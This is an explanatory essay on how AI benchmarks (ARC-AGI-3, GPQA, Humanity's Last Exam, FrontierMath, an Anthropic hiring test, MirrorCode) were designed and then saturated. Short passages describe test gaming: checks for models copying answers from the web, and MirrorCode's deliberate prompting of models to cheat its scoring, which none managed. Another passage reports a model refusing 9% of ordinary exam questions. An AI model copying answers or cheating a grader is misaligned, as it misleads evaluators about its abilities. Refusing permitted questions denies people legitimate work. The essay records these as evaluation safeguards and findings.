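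OpenAI had not made its two settings for ARC-AGI-3. It argued that its models train with retained reasoning and that customers use them that way. Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs.

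From September the foundation published both scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized many reports, including The Next Web's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used OpenAI's settings. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large gain in two months.

The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. The standard harness tests both whether a model can learn a game and whether it writes itself good notes, which is a useful but separate skill.

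Comparisons between companies are harder to settle because using the same harness doesn't handicap every model equally if their developers trained them to store information differently. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but behind it when each model uses its provider's harness.

### The foundation's reckoning

With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected that "action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI", because even a machine able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

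Under the foundation's published criterion, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it matches human action efficiency on private games it has not seen before. Astra did this a little over five months after the launch, if we count results with the provider's harness. No model had done it with the standard harness by early December 2026. But Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard harness was probably above the average person's, since OpenAI used human play to estimate the average at 48% and the private games are harder than the public ones.

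Action efficiency does not measure the thinking between actions, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game finished. Action efficiency also does not account for what the model learned before the test, which Chollet's formula counts as priors or experience.

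OpenAI may have trained Astra on many other games, so prior practice may still explain part of its score. Imitations of the public games alone would probably not have been enough, because the private games are so different. In its April 2026 paper, the foundation had argued that models reasoned well only in areas their training covered and had limited ability to cope with new ones. Astra's result suggests, but doesn't prove, that this limit had loosened.

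The foundation called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but did not call it artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside a test.

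Leaked games are less of a concern in the foundation's own contest, because entrants' programs run offline on games that commercial models have never received. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December 2026 with 72.56%, but the track's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. However, contestants build their programs specifically for these games, which the official leaderboard is meant to exclude.

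Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas, whereas solvers of the earlier versions had to discover a rule that a designer had already written.

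## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, questions written by experts

Unlike ARC-AGI, which was designed to require as little knowledge as possible, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam test knowledge that very few people have. A model can often answer a common question because its training data contains the answer many times over. The two exams are based on the theory that recall won't be enough for a question that takes years of specialist study and that a web search can't settle. To answer it, a model would need expert knowledge of the field and the ability to reason about it as an expert does.

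### GPQA, tested on people with search engines

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Rein's team wanted material for research on how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do, so the questions had to be hard for people outside the field but have answers that experts could agree on.

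A specialist who had a PhD or was working towards one wrote each GPQA question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried it and suggested changes. The writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried it with access to the web. Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders didn't.

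Rein and colleagues tested their claim that GPQA's questions were Google-proof, whereas Levesque and colleagues had made the same claim about their pronoun puzzles without testing it on anyone. Clever outsiders with a search engine spent more than half an hour per question on average and scored 34%. Specialists scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. When GPQA was published, the best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly higher than the outsiders.

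Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that, roughly, both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored about 78% on Diamond, while experts with PhDs recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. If the criterion is beating those experts, GPQA lasted ten months.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI estimates that models saturated GPQA in the winter of 2025, about two years after its publication. OpenAI's o1 scored much higher on it than earlier models had, but did not saturate it as it did some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard. Burnham thinks GPQA lasted longer because of the effort that went into it. Many experts reviewed each question and tried answering one another's, which showed, for example, that physicists did find the chemistry questions hard.

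Careful checking keeps the answer key accurate, so scores remain informative for longer as they rise, though it doesn't make the questions harder. According to a reader's list of figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the model scored 94.1% on Diamond. It could hardly have scored that high if a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong. GPQA may also have outlasted the mathematics tests because its questions require specialist facts as well as long reasoning, and o1 mainly improved the reasoning.

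### Filtering out what models can answer

GPQA's writers relied mainly on people to find out which questions were hard. Adversarial filtering uses models instead. An influential early example is HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019. It gives the start of a description of an everyday activity and asks which of four endings comes next. One ending is real and a language model wrote the other three. The filter worked as follows:

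1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each description.
2. A second model, BERT, trains on part of the collection to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the rest of the collection, software replaces the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with new ones.
4. The process repeats with a new random split until replacing endings no longer makes the questions much harder for BERT.

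People then removed the machine-written endings that they found plausible. On the finished test, people scored over 95% and the best model scored under 48%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, just under four years after publication.

The filter for Humanity's Last Exam removed whole questions, as WinoGrande's did, whereas HellaSwag's kept the questions and replaced wrong answers. It ran while people were still writing questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tried text-only questions on two smaller or earlier versions of o1 as well. A question with an exact answer was kept only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could be kept even if one model got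 it right, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers and organisers cut these to 6,000 candidates, then to 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set.

An invented example shows how such a filter affects scores. Writers submit 1,000 questions with exact answers, but 50 have wrong answer keys. Models A and B each answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, and B correctly answers half of those that A gets wrong. Experts answer 90% of the 950 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the models'. No answer from a model or an expert matches a wrong key.

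| | All drafts | Questions A fails | Questions A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 240 | 145 |
| Wrong keys | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Experts' score | 86% | 71% | 59% |
| Model A's score | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B's score | 76% | 40% | 0% |

On the full set of drafts, the experts are about ten points ahead of model A. After A has filtered the questions, they are 71 points ahead, although neither the experts nor the model has changed. A also appears to be 40 points worse than B, an equally good model. Adding B to the filter makes the comparison between the two models fair, but it raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys to a third, because those questions pass every filter. As a designer uses more and better models, a larger share of the surviving questions have wrong keys.

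Filtering also distorts measures of confidence. Suppose A assigned 80% confidence to every answer, which matches its accuracy on the sound drafts. On the filtered test, its confidence is still 80% but all its answers are wrong, so it looks very overconfident.

### The exam in January 2025

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be named as an author of the paper.

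Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene script inscription on a Roman tombstone. To enforce the rule against searchable questions, the organisers looked for ones that a model answered correctly only with web search. They checked these by hand and removed any that were easy to look up.

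At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter out questions that models could answer, so they should have scored close to zero. They scored higher because a model's answers vary between attempts, and it sometimes gets a question right that it missed before. The organisers cautioned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

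DeepSeek R1 is a better check because it was not one of the models used to filter the questions. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. An outside model can score much higher when a filter has mostly picked out another model's quirks, as Model B did with 40% in the invented example. R1's low score therefore suggests that the questions were hard for models of that generation in general.

The models also gave a confidence figure for each answer, and these figures typically differed from their accuracy by 73 to 89 points. The organisers concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. That is probably true, but the filter must account for some of the gap.

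The designers did not expect the exam to stay hard for long. In the original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. The later version in *Nature* omits this remark. It adds that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

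### From 8% to 59% in seventeen months

Scores without tools reflect what a model knows and can work out. With tools, the model can also search the web and run code, so the two kinds of score need separate columns.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | – |
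| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

The organisers measured the first three scores. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the Gemini 3 score as the highest up to 12 February 2026. If we count only runs without tools, the designers' guess of 50% by the end of 2025 was therefore a few months too early, which is very accurate for this field.

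A model with web access may find the exam's answers, which are public. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam and had another model check every transcript for copied answers. Answers confirmed as copied counted as wrong.

Tools added 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Mythos 5. These gains are modest given that the models could reason without limit and search most of the web, which supports the claim that few of the answers are easy to look up. But that was also supposed to be why models would struggle, and scores rose from 8% to 59% without any lookup. Either training had given the models far more specialist knowledge than this explanation implied, or they could work out answers they didn't know. Contamination may also account for some of the rise, since the questions have been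 online since January 2025. The organisers therefore list later models separately, and they keep the private set to check for contamination.

Results also depend on who runs the exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 53%, the highest it had given any model at the time. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which led it to refuse 9% of the questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 4.8 scored a little over seven points lower on the whole exam, so using it for 9% of the questions would normally lower the score by less than one point. That leaves most of the six-point difference from Anthropic's own figure unexplained. Different prompts, settings or marking methods could account for it.

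### How many of the answers are wrong?

The organisers did not ask reviewers to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions using AI and human experts. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading given published research.

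The organisers replied with their own figures. They had hired students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and had revised the exam after each round. They estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public questions. A panel of reviewers disputed about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. That share rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed, a rule the organisers compared to FutureHouse's method.

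They gave two reasons why an outside reviewer might wrongly reject an answer. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which the literature may not cover. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer may find no source that proves it. Both are reasonable defences of particular questions, but an answer that only its author can confirm is a weak basis for marking anyone else wrong.

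In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One disputed question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The problem was to say how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than always, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. The original answer might still be right for real hardware, so the question was ambiguous as well as arguably wrong.

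Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so they don't show that 46% of the keys were wrong. The share of text-only questions whose wording or answer changed can be estimated from the results. With the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of that exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison.

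| Estimate | Questions covered | Disputed or changed | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | All public questions | 15.4% | 85% |
| Organisers, panel | Biology, chemistry, health | 18% | 82% |
| Organisers, one dissenter | Biology, chemistry, health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | 29% | 71% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | about 26% | 74% |

The last column is calculated as if a perfect test-taker would get every disputed question wrong, which is too pessimistic. Some changes only fixed notation, and models still got 8–20% of the changed questions right under the original answer key. If a perfect test-taker got 20% of them right, the ceiling in the last row would rise from 74% to about 79%.

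The Alibaba team's corrections may also favor models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. Where the experts deferred to the models, the new answer key would be more likely to match models' answers.

The 689 uncertain questions could lower the ceiling further. If all of them also had wrong answer keys, a perfect test-taker would score less than 50%, but Mythos 5 has already scored 59% without tools. The ceiling seems most likely to be between 75% and 85%.

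Humanity's Last Exam has no measured human baseline. The only human figure in circulation comes from Live Science, which writes that experts score around 90% in their own fields but doesn't say who took the test or how many questions they answered. The estimates above also cast doubt on this figure, because it is higher than even the organisers' implied ceiling. To reach it, experts would have to agree with the answer key more often than the organisers' own auditors did.

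As of June 2026, Mythos 5 had scored 59.0% without tools, 16 points below a ceiling of 75% and 26 below one of 85%, so the exam was not yet saturated. The organisers plan to move researchers to a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, once models reach what they call the noise ceiling. Artificial Analysis still used both GPQA and the original exam in its combined index in June 2026, but according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the November version had dropped GPQA and replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond.

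## FrontierMath, problems at the level of mathematical research

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems secret, whereas most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first 300 problems, according to Henry's (2026) article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

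### What a problem demands

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI sorted the first 300 problems into three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at hard undergraduate or olympiad level, Tier 2 suits an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early PhD.

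In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdocs. Each writer spent weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into one question with a definite answer.

A model can run Python code while it works, but each run stops after 30 seconds. The model has a limit of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and must answer once it has used 660,000. It answers with a short Python function that returns, for example, a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program checks the result, and the model's explanation does not count toward the score.

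The designers wanted answers that nobody could guess by luck. A random guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, according to Ars Technica's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024).

### Why it was supposed to last

FrontierMath was meant to be hard because of the reasoning it required, whereas *Humanity's Last Exam* relied on obscure knowledge. *Thinking Machines* (2025) summarises the claim as follows: the problems require many steps of deep reasoning and can't be solved by brute force or shortcuts. Since the problems were new, a model could not simply remember the answers.

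Mathematicians whom Epoch AI interviewed gave two further reasons to expect slow progress. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers, which leaves a model little to learn from. He also thought that models were very bad at learning from an approach that had failed. Mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from one.

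Tao described the FrontierMath problems he saw as "extremely challenging". Ars Technica quotes his view that, in the near term, about the only way to solve them without an expert in the field was to pair someone like a graduate student in a related field with AI and algebra software. Henry reports that Tao also estimated that AI might be unable to solve the hardest of the original tiers for several years.

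Epoch AI made a bolder prediction about Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes its description of the problems, with "some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". The word "potentially" makes the prediction hard to refute, but the description shows how difficult the designers believed the problems were.

### The o3 score and OpenAI's money

At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it.

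A contractor complained in an online post that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising and whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI also admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

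OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI had also measured the 25% score itself. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying his team had not yet verified it.

Epoch AI's later runs did not reproduce OpenAI's figure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Epoch AI's best result was GPT-5's 24.8%, and o3 came fifth. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated or exaggerated. One possible reason for the difference, mentioned in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, is that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

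A model that had trained on the solutions should do much better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

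Anthropic doesn't have the kind of access OpenAI has, yet its Claude Fable 5 later scored 87.8% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. OpenAI's access therefore can't explain most of the rise in scores. It could still have helped o3, because none of these comparisons includes that model's original run.

### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
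| November 2024 | Best models | under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | 25.2% | – |
| July 2025 | Best model | – | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8%, revised set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6%, revised set |

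The systems did not all work under the same conditions. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, used its own tools and had no limit on tokens. Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems themselves so that Google's developers never saw them.

The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two of the 43 problems in the revised Tier 4 are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Every problem in the tier had then been solved by a model at least once, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

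By that criterion, Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Tao's estimate for Tier 3 was probably also too long, because within two years of his remark models had saturated Tier 4, which was designed to be harder. Forecasters were surprised too. At one point, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026.

### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

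Part of the jump between May and June 2026 came from a better answer key. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, so Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. The 12 June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Earlier human checks had put the error rate near 5%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

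If the answer key was wrong for all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a model that answered every Tier 4 problem correctly would previously have scored only 62%. The real figure was probably higher, because a flaw in a problem doesn't always change its answer. Some faults were in the marking. Epoch AI had already found in January 2026 that its software was rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, including answers from GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

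These errors made FrontierMath look harder than it was. As listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham reported in October 2025 that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and judged that the models available then could solve less than 70%. The audit later found that 58% of the problems were free of errors. The solved problems were not necessarily the error-free ones, but some problems that seemed too hard for the models probably just had wrong answers in the key.

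### Proof, calculation or a good guess

A model taking FrontierMath only needs the right answer, so it can calculate small cases, spot a pattern and extend it without the proof that a mathematician would need to report a result.

A rule that makes random guesses fail does not protect against informed guesses. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining ten points on its edge with straight lines. With one to five points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model might assume that the number doubles each time and wrongly answer 512. Another might fit a fourth-degree polynomial to the same five numbers and get full marks for the correct answer, 256, without proving it.

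When FrontierMath's Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems, and some of those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote two problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved them too, with valid solutions that used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem with a shortcut from a 2011 preprint.

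The models also lost marks by guessing. The researcher who wrote one problem they had not solved thought they failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he had needed to prove it in his own research, he had found that the truth was subtler.

Other solutions looked more like mathematics. Dan Romik, a number theorist, was impressed by how GPT-5.2 Pro solved his problem, and another problem author approved of a solution but found its written explanation not rigorous enough. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was also Pantone's. It had no easy shortcut, and he said Astra's method was close to his own.

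Having a checkable answer made some problems easier than the research behind them. The problem's writer had also done part of the work by finding a question that was worth asking and had a definite answer. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2024 that solving its problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs". It wrote in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that the short-answer format rewards deep background knowledge and precise calculation.

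But high scores did reflect an ability to do research. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematical research on their own. Tao had thought in 2024 that unassisted research was very unlikely within three or four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, had guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Astra itself helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. AI proofs of famous conjectures followed that autumn.

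### Problems nobody has solved

In January 2026 Epoch AI launched a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Because there are no known answers to compare against, each problem has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works.

One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. No computer could try every possible grid, because there are 2 to the power of 446,224 of them.

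Epoch AI gives a model four attempts at each problem, with web search, programming tools and a million tokens of output per attempt. Others can also submit solutions they found with AI. The collection grew to 50 problems in July 2026.

The first problem solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with obtaining the solution from an AI. Brian considered the solution publishable in a specialist journal. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported that three people and Claude had found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally counted that problem as solved by AI.

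Credit was hard to assign for another result that month. A team solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23 that required finding an equation whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries. One member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. In September it added a "human + AI" label for work in which AI was instrumental but didn't act alone, and applied it to several problems.

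The number of problems solved is a poor measure of progress, because the list keeps changing. In March, Epoch AI removed a problem after an AI produced a solution, because no solution to it would have been worth publishing on its own. In July, it dropped Brian's problem because it wasn't notable enough.

Unsolved problems avoid two weaknesses of the original tiers. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and solving one of these problems is itself real research, so there is no question of whether success would carry over. Burnham points out that a mathematician wants each of these problems solved for its own sake.

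However, few problems are both interesting and checkable in this way. The solution must be an object that a program can test, which excludes many of the theorems that mathematicians care about. Verifiers can also be faulty. Epoch AI withdrew two problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution. It withdrew a third after losing confidence that the requested counterexample existed in a size small enough to check. A model's failure is also hard to interpret if the problem might be impossible.

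OpenAI doesn't own this collection, but it is the only company to have bought access to the verifiers. It can use them to test far more attempts than Epoch AI's four, but the access doesn't include any solutions.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks for full proofs, which allows a wider choice of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 of the 652 open questions on a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one for no more than $300, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two, or 3%, in the same month that it scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The proof requirement explains only part of that gap, because mathematicians had already solved every Tier 4 problem but none of the 68.

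Both collections become less useful for comparing models once solutions are published. A later model may have had access to them, so only the first model to solve a problem certainly did so without help from an earlier solution.

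## Long programming tasks: a hiring test and MirrorCode

FrontierMath's designers looked for problems that needed difficult ideas. A task made up entirely of easy steps can also be hard if there are enough of them, because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, but only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000. Length was part of the defence against AI in an Anthropic hiring test, and it is the main source of difficulty in MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR.

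### Anthropic's hiring test

In late 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and needed more performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test for applicants. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, from January 2026, describes how successive Claude models beat it.

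Applicants had four hours to speed up a slow program that ran on a simulation of an imaginary chip. The program traced paths through a branching set of data one operation at a time, but the chip could do far more at once. It had several cores, each core could start several instructions per clock cycle, and a single instruction could process many numbers. Programs that needed fewer cycles scored better. Hume left enough room for improvement that even strong applicants would not finish everything.

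Applicants could use AI, as they would at work. Hume thought this was safe because AI has more trouble with longer problems, so people would still have to show their own skill.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. One early applicant scored far above everyone else, joined the company and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, with little on their CVs to suggest how good they were.

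By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. If that counts as beating the test, the first version lasted a little over a year, although the test could still identify the strongest applicants.

Hume looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the starting point of version 2. The new version dropped the work on multiple cores, which Claude had already solved, and added new features to the chip. It depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks. The shorter limit probably helped the machines, since people typically spent half of it reading and understanding the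 problem.

Version 2 lasted several months. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in less than an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people did, that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint makes this run a poor measure of what the model could do alone, but Opus 4.5 beat the human score in more rigorous runs with Anthropic's own harness.

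### Puzzles unlike the job

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people working with AI still contributed a lot at Anthropic, so a test ought to be able to measure that contribution. Others suggested passing only applicants who did much better than Claude alone. But Claude worked so quickly that applicants would spend their time trying to understand what it had just done, and their best strategy might be just to watch.

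Hume next tried a new problem based on one of the trickiest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. It involved swapping the rows and columns of a table of data without causing conflicts in the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the swap by reorganising the rest of the computation. When Hume blocked that solution, the model got stuck, but it solved the problem after he gave it a larger thinking budget. He concluded that he had chosen badly, because engineers on many kinds of chip had struggled with the same problem and the training data contained plenty about it.

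Hume then designed a much stranger test, with puzzles in the style of Zachtronics, a studio known for games in which players write programs with tiny, awkward sets of instructions. In one game, a chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two values. Applicants have to solve Hume's puzzles with as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to build their own or ask an AI to do it. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could outperform the model on the full set.

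This version consists of separate small puzzles and now relies on their being unfamiliar, much as ARC-AGI does, rather than on length. It is also less realistic, and Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." He says that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. These skills are hard to test objectively in two hours, and the puzzles don't closely resemble any of them.

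Early scores nevertheless agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work. The evidence that the puzzles resist AI is weaker, because it comes from testing Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

### MirrorCode and the size of a program

MirrorCode uses far longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code (the text its programmers wrote). The model has no internet access, but it gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but not read. All 25 are command-line programs, where the user types a command and the program prints text in reply.

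Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the model's version prints exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing a list of answers. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, to prevent the model's version from running the original and copying its output. Epoch AI also told models to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

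Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, wanted a type of task that he could make harder almost without limit while keeping the same rules. He could do this by choosing larger programs. The simplest command-line tools have ten or a hundred lines of code, while the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has tens of millions. By spring 2026, the largest programs he had added to MirrorCode had around 100,000 lines.

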